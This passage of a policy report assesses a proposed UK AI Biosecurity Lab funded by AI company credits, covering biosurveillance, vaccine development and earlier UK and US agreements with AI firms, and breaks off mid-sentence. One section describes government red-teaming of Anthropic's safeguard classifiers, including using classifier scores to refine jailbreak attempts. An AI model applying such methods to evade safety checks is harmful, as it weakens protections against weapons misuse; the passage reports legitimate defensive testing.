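The difficulty is the number of false alarms. If 200 sites each tracked 50 signals a day, and one check in every 1,000 produced a false alarm, analysts would get ten false alarms a day. If a real event happened once a month, they would have to work through about 300 false alarms to find it.

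A language model could help most here. For each alert, an agent could check the laboratory's records for signs of contamination, read hospital and veterinary reports from the same area, and write a short assessment for an analyst. OpenAI's biodefence plan lists similar uses, but only as "potential applications" intended to strengthen existing surveillance, not replace it. Matching the fragments doesn't need a language model, because specialised software does it faster and much more cheaply.

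A model also cannot find a virus that the sequencing machine missed. If a new virus accounts for one in every 100 million fragments in a city's sewage, reading a billion fragments will turn up about ten from the virus. To find ten earlier, when the virus was half as common, the laboratory would have to read two billion. Earlier warning therefore requires more sequencing, which somebody has to pay for in cash.

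### What Britain already has

Britain already has part of the sampling network the Lab needs. Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London pioneered metagenomic testing for patients with severe chest infections, and in late 2024 the government announced plans to extend it to up to 30 NHS sites. UKHSA tests sewage for polio. In 2022 it found the virus in London's sewage, although doctors had seen no cases of paralysis. Health officials then offered a vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. APHA tests dead wild birds for avian flu. In its 2023 Biological Security Strategy, the government promised a National Biosurveillance Network to connect such work.

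The Lab's detection work could therefore be mostly software, which is a good use of credits, as long as UKHSA, APHA and the NHS let the Lab use their data.

The models' reliability is less clear. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues tested five models on 750 research tasks written by 173 scientists. Each task had a detailed marking scheme, and a model passed if it earned at least 70% of the marks. GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks, ahead of OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 (25.7%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (23.6%). There were 171 tasks that no model passed.

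GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but only 28.1% of those that came with files or web links. Surveillance analysts work mainly with files, such as tables of cases and genetic sequences, so the lower figure is a better guide to how well the model would help with detection. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which would presumably score higher. However, OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, although 453 outside experts reviewed the tasks and nearly all found the work realistic.

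The best model overall did not score highest on every task. Gemini scored higher than every other model on 214 tasks, which is a reason for the Lab to use more than one supplier even when it has not lost access to any of them.

### The path to a vaccine or treatment

Although AI helps most with the early steps, it can contribute something at every stage of developing a countermeasure.

| Stage | What AI can shorten | What still takes time or cash |
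|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Reading papers, comparing genomes, predicting protein shapes | Samples of the pathogen; experiments to confirm the target |
| Designing candidates | Proposing and ranking proteins or drug molecules | Expert review |
| Laboratory tests | Planning experiments, analysing results | Staff, materials, equipment, secure rooms |
| Safety tests before human trials | Predicting harmful effects, dropping weak candidates early | Tests in cells and animals |
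| Trials in people | Drafting protocols, analysing data | Clinics, volunteers, waiting for immune responses and side effects |
| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | The regulator's assessment |
| Manufacturing | Adjusting the process, forecasting demand | Factories, raw materials, quality checks, buyers |

The UK government took a similar view in its *AI for Science Strategy* (2025). It focused on the preclinical phase, before any trial in people, because it expected the greatest opportunities for AI there.

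Paperwork is one of the few parts of the later stages that a language model could shorten directly. In *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*, the global health non-profit PATH describes working with the vaccine funder CEPI to assess AI for drafting trial protocols, the detailed plans regulators must see before a trial can start.

### What the AI companies have found

In the largest experiment, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory to look for a cheaper way to make protein without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein was 40% below the best earlier result, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The trade outlet SynBioBeta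 reported that the cost fell from $698 to $422 a gram. The technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports 27% more protein per litre.

Cheaper protein would let the Lab test more vaccine candidates for the same money. But OpenAI and Ginkgo worked with only one protein, a standard fluorescent one, and one cell-free system. People still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedures. OpenAI compared the result with earlier published work, not with scientists using the same robots, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5 and how much from running 36,000 tests.

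A second OpenAI test compared GPT-Rosalind's results with 57 earlier scores from human experts on two tasks, predicting what an RNA sequence would do and writing new sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. The model's best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and around the 84th on writing sequences.

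Counting only the best of ten attempts can raise a ranking a lot. An average expert whose attempts varied as much as the whole group's scores would rank at about the 91st percentile on average if only the best of ten counted. A model's attempts probably vary less than that, so the prediction score is still impressive. The 84th percentile is weaker evidence of expert ability, especially if OpenAI chose the best submission after seeing the scores.

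OpenAI later tested a newer version of GPT-Rosalind on predicting how a change to a laboratory procedure would affect the result. It scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. This improvement is useful for working out why an experiment failed, but OpenAI used private data, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that GPT-6 models, which are general models, designed protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. A treatment often has to bind to part of a virus, but binding alone doesn't prove that it will stop an infection. Still, the result suggests that the Lab could use its OpenAI credits for some design work that previously needed a specialist model like Basecamp's.

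In Google's best-known test of this kind, in early 2025, the microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The team had spent years finding the answer and had not yet published it. Within two days, the system ranked the same explanation first among its suggestions. The result is less striking because the team's earlier papers contained part of the answer. It also shows only that AI can shorten the search for an idea, since the team had already done the experiments that confirmed this one.

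### Evidence from outside the companies

Independent evidence is much scarcer and concerns different kinds of AI. *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained*, an article by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, describes a University of Cambridge vaccine that researchers designed entirely with AI and have now tested in people. This is the furthest any AI-designed vaccine has progressed towards use. Early trials mainly check safety and immune response, so larger trials are needed to find out whether the vaccine prevents disease. The Lab also can't learn much from this trial about Claude or GPT-Rosalind, the models its credits are for.

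OpenAI gave CEPI access to GPT-Rosalind partly for use in an Ebola outbreak that had just begun in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026. Neither organisation appears to have published an estimate of how much time the model saved.

### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of scientists recognising a new pandemic threat. The first Covid-19 vaccine to pass a large trial and win approval took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome.

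The UK government also has a 100-day target, but for an earlier stage of development than CEPI's. By 2030, it wants to be able to develop "trial-ready drugs within 100 days", while CEPI wants a vaccine ready for use in that time.

Design may take up only a small part of the time needed to develop a vaccine, as it did for Covid-19. According to the strategy, an mRNA vaccine was available in a record 63 days, but that is when the first volunteer in Moderna's trial received a dose. American regulators authorised the vaccine nine months later. Moderna had settled on its design within days of seeing the virus's genome, so an AI model that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved less than a week of the roughly 11 months from genome to authorisation.

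But coronaviruses were an unusually favourable case. Scientists already knew from related viruses which protein to target, and developers had spent years preparing mRNA technology for other diseases. For a less familiar virus, finding a target could take far longer, and AI could save much more time. The Lab could do some of this work before an outbreak starts, by designing and testing candidates for whole families of viruses.

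The 2026 Ebola outbreak has been a hard test of the mission. It is caused by Bundibugyo ebolavirus, a relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic of 2014–16. Lurie and Kelland (2026), in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, reported that the international emergency declaration came 12 days after the World Health Organization learned of the first cases, compared with 138 days in West Africa. CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. Researchers dosed the first trial volunteers 80 days after the first reported case.

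That was very fast, but the outbreak spread faster. By 13 September, Congo had reported more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), and there was still no licensed vaccine.

Detecting an outbreak ten days earlier would bring vaccination forward as much as designing the vaccine ten days faster, and would also let health workers start isolating patients and tracing their contacts sooner.

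### What credits cannot buy

The Lab will need experienced scientists to check what the models produce. On 109 of the *LifeSciBench* tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the marks on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. A partly correct answer can be more dangerous than an obviously bad one, because it takes an expert to notice the missing step. If the Lab uses more AI, its scientists will have to spend more time on review. The UK government's science strategy also reports shortages of research software engineers, data specialists and other technical staff, whom the Lab would have to pay in cash.

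Outbreak data also cost money, even when the analysis is done on a computer. CEPI is spending $3.9 million (about £2.9 million) on three projects that combine case reports, laboratory results, genetic sequences and population movements to forecast the Ebola outbreak and help plan vaccine trials. The Lab might use its credits for similar work, but somebody first has to collect samples from patients, often in another country, and persuade organisations to share their data.

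British health records are not readily available either. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, are putting up to £600 million, six times the Lab's public funding, into a Health Data Research Service that will give researchers a single point of access to large health datasets. The Lab could benefit greatly from the service, but its credits will not make the service open sooner or settle who may see patients' records.

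Safety testing is another limit. AI can predict how the body will absorb and break down a drug and whether it might be toxic, which helps researchers drop bad candidates early. But these predictions depend on good data from earlier experiments, and regulators must be willing to accept the predictions as evidence. The government is investing £30 million in a preclinical research hub to develop better laboratory models of human disease. Until regulators trust these methods enough to replace older ones, developers will still need tests in cells and animals.

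Trials are more expensive. CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) announced up to $16.5 million (about £12.3 million) for the Egyptian company Minapharm to take one Ebola vaccine through preclinical work and a first trial in people. At that price, the Lab's entire £100 million would pay for eight such projects and leave almost nothing for staff or buildings. CEPI is backing five candidates against this one virus because some will probably fail. Five at Minapharm's price would cost about £62 million before any reached a large trial.

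A successful vaccine still needs a factory and a buyer. Companies have little commercial reason to develop a vaccine for a rare disease that mostly affects poor countries. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* describes a joint plan with CEPI to address this through "push" funding, which pays for development, and "pull" funding, which rewards a company for delivering a product. Armed forces could also buy such vaccines, since they need protection against diseases that have no ordinary market. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Report Release* (2026) introduces a study with CEPI and RAND Europe of how defence and health bodies could work together on the 100 Days Mission. Dstl's role in the National AI Biosecurity Initiative gives Britain a way to try this.

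### Is two pounds of credits for each pound of cash sensible?

If both companies deliver in full, the Lab will have £2 of model use for every £1 of public money. Few biology laboratories would choose that mix. Physical work can be the main expense even in a highly automated laboratory. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told SynBioBeta that she expects more experiments to move to robotic laboratories where materials account for most of the cost.

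The two-to-one mix makes more sense when AI examines many candidates for each one that the Lab tests. For example, the Lab would match that ratio if it spent £200 of credits choosing a candidate for a laboratory test that costs £100. The value of that spending depends on how much it improves the Lab's choices.

| How often a tested candidate works | Laboratory cost per success | Credits per success | Total |
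|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, without AI | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| 1 in 50, with AI | £5,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 |
| 1 in 20, with AI | £2,000 | £4,000 | £6,000 |

These invented numbers illustrate why free credits change the decision. If AI only doubled the success rate, it would not be worth the Lab buying the model use itself, because the total cost would rise by half. With donated credits, the same project would halve the Lab's cash spending. If AI raised the success rate fivefold, the model use would be worth buying at full price.

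The ratio of credits to cash also looks less extreme across all British biosecurity spending. The £65 million that HM Treasury set aside for biosurveillance and countermeasures can pay for some of the work that credits cannot. CEPI (2026) announced in September that Britain had pledged it up to £100 million for its 2027–2031 programme, the same amount as the Lab's public funding. If both are counted, credits come to about 75 pence for each pound of cash. But the Lab will not control that money, and CEPI has to spend its share on global priorities, so a promising British design could still wait a long time for funding.

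The mix is therefore reasonable for a gift but would make a poor complete budget. It suits detection better than countermeasures, because UKHSA and others already pay for much of the sampling, whereas the Lab could easily design far more countermeasures than it can afford to test.

Benchmarks cannot show whether the balance is right. In its biodefence plan, OpenAI calls for measurements that "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress". To test detection, the Lab could run an AI system alongside UKHSA's existing methods for a year, then compare how early each one raised the alarm, how many false alarms it produced and what it missed. Testing the system on past Covid-19 data would be a much weaker test, because every current model's training data includes information about the pandemic.

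For countermeasures, the Lab could give similar problems to teams with and without the models, and measure the time and cash each team needed to produce a candidate that passed independent laboratory tests. It could also run an exercise with an unfamiliar virus sequence and time each step needed before a trial could begin.

The Lab should also record which stages delay projects. If scientists often wait for analysis while laboratory equipment stands idle, the large supply of credits is helping to ease the bottleneck. If good designs wait months for a test while credits expire, more model use will only lengthen the queue. Ministers would then need to find more cash, or ask OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for some of the experiments as well.

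## How does this compare with the companies' earlier agreements with the UK?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first promised the UK government access to their models in 2023. No law required them to provide it, but they have mostly kept the promise, though sometimes a year or more late. Their later agreements with the UK dealt mainly with testing models, helping scientists and finding uses for AI in public services, and few included a sum of money. Before the Lab, OpenAI had promised £5.6 million to a British-run research fund, about one eighteenth of what it has now promised the Lab.

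| Agreement | Main promise | Stated value | Legally binding? | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access, June 2023 | Early or priority access to models | None | No | First public evidence of pre-release tests of Claude in June 2024 |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Cooperation on testing before and after release | None | No | AISI tests models by voluntary agreement |
| Anthropic memorandum, February 2025 | Better online public services; research with AISI | None | No | Work on an assistant for the GOV.UK website |
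| OpenAI memorandum, July 2025 | Uses for AI in government and business; infrastructure | None | No | ChatGPT for justice officials; computing project paused |
| Alignment Project, from July 2025 | Cash and computing for safety research | £5.6m from OpenAI | Terms not public | Grants to 60 projects |
| Google DeepMind memorandum, December 2025 | Priority access to models for scientists and AISI | None | No | Joint research with AISI; automated laboratory due in 2026 |
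| Nvidia pledge, October 2026 | Computing for safety research | $250m | Terms not settled at launch | Too early to judge |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | Credits, computing, access and support | Up to £200m | Terms not public | Too early to judge |

### Early access in 2023

In May 2023 the heads of the three companies met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Time reported that each agreed to give the government its latest models before release, so that a new taskforce of British officials could test them for dangers. On 12 June Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced a looser commitment by the companies to give "early or priority access" to models for research and safety.

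If testers find a dangerous capability before release, the company has time to fix it or delay the launch, but "priority access" could begin after the public already has the model. Sunak named no models and set no dates, so it would have been hard to prove that a company had broken its word.

The taskforce started with £100 million of public money, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised to provide it with models. The Lab has the same amount of public money and support from the same three companies, but this time two of them have stated how much their help is worth.

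In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. All three companies attended the session on testing, along with Meta, Microsoft, xAI and others. The UK government presented the outcome as a move away from relying on companies alone to decide whether their models were safe. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute.

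The session produced a weaker text. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants accepted that somebody should assess the risks of new models before and after release, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. No company committed to giving the new institute any model.

The statement also made each government responsible for external tests of models "developed within their countries". OpenAI and Anthropic develop theirs mainly in the United States, so the US government had the stronger claim to test them. The statement preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens from models used in their countries, but did not explain how they could do so if a company refused to cooperate.

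By the spring of 2024 the arrangement seemed to be failing. The AI Safety Newsletter summarised a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that companies could not satisfy a different tester in every country. Outsiders could not easily check the report because companies and AISI normally do not publicly discuss unreleased models.

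In June 2024, a year after Sunak's speech, Anthropic announced that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This was the first public evidence that AISI had pre-release access to a Claude model. AISI and its American counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, 18 months after the speech. The Lab's supporters should expect a similar wait if its agreements don't include dates, even if the companies fully intend to help.

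### How AISI's testing worked

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the most detailed public description of this testing. The collaboration began with occasional consultations and became a continuing partnership, in which US and UK government testers used Anthropic's systems at several stages of development.

Much of the work concerned Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to detect and block attempts to get round its safeguards. Their main purpose at the time was to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so AISI was already doing a kind of biosecurity work. It tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave the testers:

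- prototypes of new safeguards, before customers had them
- versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected
- internal documents on how the safeguards worked, what weaknesses Anthropic already knew about and exactly which requests it prohibited
- the scores that the classifiers gave to requests.

With the unprotected versions, testers could measure how much dangerous help the model was able to give, then add safeguards one layer at a time to find out what still got through. The classifier's scores helped them improve an attack quickly, since a small fall in the score showed that a change was working even if the classifier still blocked the request. At critical times the two sides were in contact every day.

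The testers found several serious weaknesses, some of them after release. Anthropic fixed individual flaws, and in response to one jailbreak it redesigned the safeguards to resist similar attacks. This is good evidence that the testers had real access, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. It is weaker evidence about how often testing works, because Anthropic chose which findings to describe and had a reason to choose problems it could fix.

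The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot require a company to cooperate or to delay a launch. In October 2026, its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* confirmed that AISI was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and would work with developers on good practice, which might later inform formal standards. Under a voluntary system, companies may share known weaknesses more freely than they would with a regulator that could punish them. But they can also stop sharing, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

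Anthropic has already let AISI, a British public body, use versions of Claude with no safeguards, which is an encouraging precedent for the Lab's trusted access. That is more access than the Lab would need for most vaccine work. But AISI used those versions to find flaws that Anthropic wanted to fix. The Lab would use a less restricted model every day for years, perhaps with university partners, and would give Anthropic much less direct help with its safeguards.

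### Three memoranda in 2025

In 2025 the science department, DSIT, signed a memorandum of understanding with each of the three companies. All three documents are "voluntary, not legally binding".

| | Anthropic, February | OpenAI, July | Google DeepMind, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore ways to help people find government information and services online | Identify uses across government and business | Explore a version of Gemini for government; seek to develop one for schools in England |
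| Science | Explore opportunities | Possibly develop research infrastructure | Priority access to science models; support for automated laboratories |
| Work with AISI | Continue joint research | Possibly share more technical information | Priority access to frontier models; joint research |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Money | No sum | No sum | Expressly no financial commitments |

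Anthropic's agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is the shortest. Its clearest promise is to continue research with AISI on AI's abilities and security risks. The two sides also planned to look for ways to advance science by combining Anthropic's technology with British research and data. The Lab fits that description well, although neither side mentioned biosecurity.

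OpenAI's agreement covers more subjects but commits the company to less. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) uses "may" five times when describing what the partnership could involve, including work on justice, defence and education, new data centres, and safety research with AISI. OpenAI firmly agreed only to collaborate and help identify opportunities. One possibility was "AI-enabled R&D infrastructure" in areas of shared strategic interest, and the computing OpenAI has promised the Lab could be a first example.

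OpenAI (2025) presented the agreement, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a strategic partnership to speed up the adoption of AI. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* was more critical and pointed out that the agreement was not binding. That also protected the government by leaving it free to buy from Anthropic or anyone else.

Google DeepMind made the most specific promises. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), British scientists "will receive priority access" to DeepMind's newest science models. These include the AI co-scientist, AlphaGenome (which helps researchers interpret DNA), AlphaEvolve (which designs algorithms) and WeatherNext (which forecasts the weather). AISI gets priority access to DeepMind's frontier models, a promise that neither of the other memoranda contains.

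On the day DSIT published the agreement, the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth* said that DSIT and DeepMind would "now work together to determine priority access". They had not yet announced which scientists would get priority, or whether it meant earlier access, larger allowances or a faster answer to an application.

The memorandum is also vague about automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that an AI system helps to plan. The two sides agreed to "support the launch" of such facilities and to solve practical problems. DeepMind made the partnership's most concrete promise on its own website, not in the memorandum. In *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*, Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) promised that DeepMind would open its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026. Its robots would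 make and analyse hundreds of new materials a day, with Gemini built into the whole system.

That laboratory is also quite different from the Lab. It would belong to DeepMind, work on materials such as superconductors, and pursue the company's own research. British scientists might benefit from its discoveries, but the government did not say they could use its robots.

DeepMind's 2025 promise to British scientists was firmer than its 2026 promise to the Lab, which commits it only to try to provide access. But the Lab will presumably count as part of the British scientific community, and the earlier memorandum runs until about December 2028, so the Lab could use it to ask for priority access to AlphaGenome or the co-scientist. The new promise would add something if "trusted access" means models with fewer restrictions, or models that DeepMind has not offered to scientists in general.

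DeepMind signed a separate research agreement with AISI in December 2025. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) described shared access to models, data and ideas, along with joint publications. The partners planned to study AI's effects on the economy and ways to monitor the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Isaac and Larter also listed research on whether a model can harm a user's wellbeing while correctly following instructions. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* does not include this among its first topics.

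### What came of the memoranda

Anthropic's agreement led to a project that closely matches the 2025 promise to improve online services. In January 2026 the government chose the company to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the main government website, starting with advice for jobseekers. Anthropic also continued to give models to AISI for testing, at least until September 2026.

OpenAI's agreement has had more mixed results. In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice arranged to give ChatGPT to about 2,500 of its staff. OpenAI had also announced Stargate UK, a computing project with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, but it paused the project in April 2026 and blamed energy costs and regulation. The pause broke no formal commitment, because OpenAI had promised only to explore such investments.

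DeepMind's agreement has run for only a year, so it is too early to judge most of it. The company and AISI were already working together, and both had helped write a paper on monitoring models' reasoning several months before the agreement. DeepMind also counted almost 190,000 British users of AlphaFold, but their access did not depend on the agreement. The automated laboratory will be easier to judge, because DeepMind set itself a deadline of the end of 2026.

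Some of these projects might have happened without the agreements. A ministry can buy ChatGPT without a memorandum, and AISI had tested models from all three companies before 2025. The agreements probably helped most by giving officials and company staff a reason to keep talking and a minister's backing when a project stalled. Targets and dates would have made them more useful.

DSIT signed all three memoranda but no longer exists. Its successors can continue the work if the companies agree, but the memoranda are statements of intent, which a change of minister or chief executive can easily weaken. Another memorandum would not be enough for the Lab, which should last longer than most ministers.

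### The Alignment Project

The closest precedent for company funding is the Alignment Project, a fund AISI launched in July 2025 to support research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The fund began with more than £15 million from British and Canadian public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. AISI announced only the total, so it is unclear how much Anthropic gave.

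Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing time, with Amazon offering up to £5 million worth. In February 2026, OpenAI promised £5.6 million and Microsoft joined, bringing the fund to £27 million. At the same time, AISI announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

OpenAI's £5.6 million was a cash grant, so researchers could spend it much more freely than the Lab can spend its credits. The money went through AISI's existing selection process, so OpenAI did not set up its own competition or choose the winners.

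This makes the Alignment Project a better model than any of the memoranda for solving the Lab's shortage of cash. OpenAI agreed to fund alignment research in cash, even though mathematicians and computer scientists can do a lot of it without a laboratory. That agreement would be a useful precedent if ministers asked the companies to pay for some of the Lab's experiments.

The comparison is limited because an organisation can more easily give £5.6 million than £100 million, and if OpenAI had offered the Lab only cash, it would almost certainly have offered much less. But even £5.6 million from each company would provide £11.2 million for staff and experiments, equal to 11% of the Lab's public funding.

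### Nvidia's pledge

On 14 October 2026, ten days before the government announced the Lab, Nvidia pledged $250 million (about £187 million) of computing for British research on AI safety and security. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reported that Nvidia would provide $50 million a year for five years.

The recipients include Imperial College London and two new research groups, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London). They will study the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and ways to defend against real-world threats. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Imperial had not said which projects or departments would benefit.

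EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that British cloud companies would supply the computing, but that Nvidia had not yet settled which ones or on what terms. How much computing the pledge buys will depend on those terms. If an hour on one chip costs $2.50, $50 million pays for 20 million hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips for a year. At $5 an hour, it would pay for half that.

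Computing time suits this research better than model credits would. Studying how a model works internally, or retraining it to see what changes, requires a copy of the model and chips to run it on, which model credits do not provide. Nvidia's computing time should also let researchers choose among open models from many developers, although they would presumably have to use Nvidia's chips.

Unlike the commitments to the Lab, the Nvidia pledge has a published schedule. The universities should have received about $50 million of computing by October 2027, and anyone can ask whether they did. Spreading the money evenly also gives the universities time to hire people and plan experiments.

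Nvidia also plans to invest in five British startups. One of them, Boltz, builds AI models of biological molecules, so the Lab might eventually use its tools. These investments are separate from the gift of computing, and Nvidia will presumably receive shares in return.

### What is new about the Lab

The clearest change is the size and stated value of the commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put no figure on the access they promised in 2023 or in the three memoranda, probably because testing uses little computing by a large company's standards. The Lab may have agents working around the clock, so access would be of limited use to it without a large allowance, which has a price. Nvidia's pledge is almost as big, but Nvidia supplies chips rather than mainly selling access to its own models.

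A stated value also makes it easier to check what a company delivers. Nobody could calculate how much of its 2023 promise Anthropic had kept by the spring of 2024. For the Lab, an auditor could compare the £100 million that OpenAI promised with the credits issued and used. The same check would be weaker for Anthropic, which promised only a maximum.

The recipient is different too. The AI Security Institute is part of government, and DSIT signed the memoranda, so officials could call on government lawyers, security staff and ministers when they negotiated with a company. The Lab is meant to be independent and will need its own people to negotiate, or a formal arrangement to borrow the government's. The universities receiving Nvidia's computing are also independent, but they already have lawyers and finance departments, while the Lab doesn't yet have a director.

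Most of the earlier agreements gave access to models so that they could be tested for what they might do wrong. The Lab will use models to build defences such as biosurveillance systems, which need a model that works every day, whereas AISI may need a new model for only a few weeks before release. The nearest precedent in the memoranda is DeepMind's promise to explore AI tools that find and repair weaknesses in software. That promise was for cyber defence and included no computing allowance, but it was based on the same idea of giving defenders a capable model before attackers have an equally good one.

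The new arrangement is less transparent than the earlier agreements. The government published the full text of all three memoranda, including the clauses on their legal status. DeepMind's also states how long it lasts and that it gives the company no advantage in bids for government contracts. For the Lab, the Cabinet Office published only one sentence about each company's contribution. Ministers could correct this by publishing the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic once the Lab exists, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

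## How does it compare with their agreements with other governments?

The US government has received more from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind than any other government has, including models to test without safeguards and office software for a dollar or less. The companies have promised the Lab a large amount of model use with a stated value, and none of their agreements with the US government gives that to a single biosecurity organisation. The closest is Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the US Department of Energy, which also covers biological threats and includes help from Anthropic's engineers but has no stated value.

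### Access for testing

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of AISI and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and the two sides would study how to measure and reduce the risks. This was more precise than the "early or priority access" that the companies had promised Britain a year earlier, although NIST announced no payment, duration or penalty.

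The next administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the government had also renegotiated its existing agreements to reflect new instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan.

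By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part. If the Lab ever needs a model with very few restrictions, using it may be easier at a secure government site run by Dstl than in an ordinary office.

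An executive order of June 2026 added another step before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that US security agencies will use a classified test to measure a model's hacking ability. If the model exceeds a secret threshold, the government asks the developer to share it with the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary. The federation objected that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no public criteria define a trusted partner.

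The order deals with cybersecurity, but it could also delay the Lab's access to new versions of Mythos, which Anthropic offers to approved customers in both cybersecurity and biology.

Outsiders know little about how this testing works. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would see the details of the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

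At the end of that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, and the UK government has not explained this for the Lab either.

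The American testers are in a weak position. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one eighth of AISI's. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

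Officials had also asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report that three senior officials would move there because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress the center's findings, while supporters hope the move will bring more influence and money. The Lab's planned independence should protect it better from such pressure, but CAISSI has had excellent access to models largely because it is part of the US government.

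### Nearly free products

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, began offering them AI products at nominal prices through its OneGov scheme. GSA announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025) and, six days later, that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google followed with Gemini at 47 cents per agency.

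Agencies took up the offers quickly. By May 2026, they had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Some of those people may not use the tools, but OpenAI alone counted more than a million users across federal, state and local government.

GSA estimated that the AI deals had saved the federal government about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees they covered. Like the Lab's £200 million, this figure probably includes a lot of use that nobody would have bought at full price.

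All three offers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and each company handled this differently:

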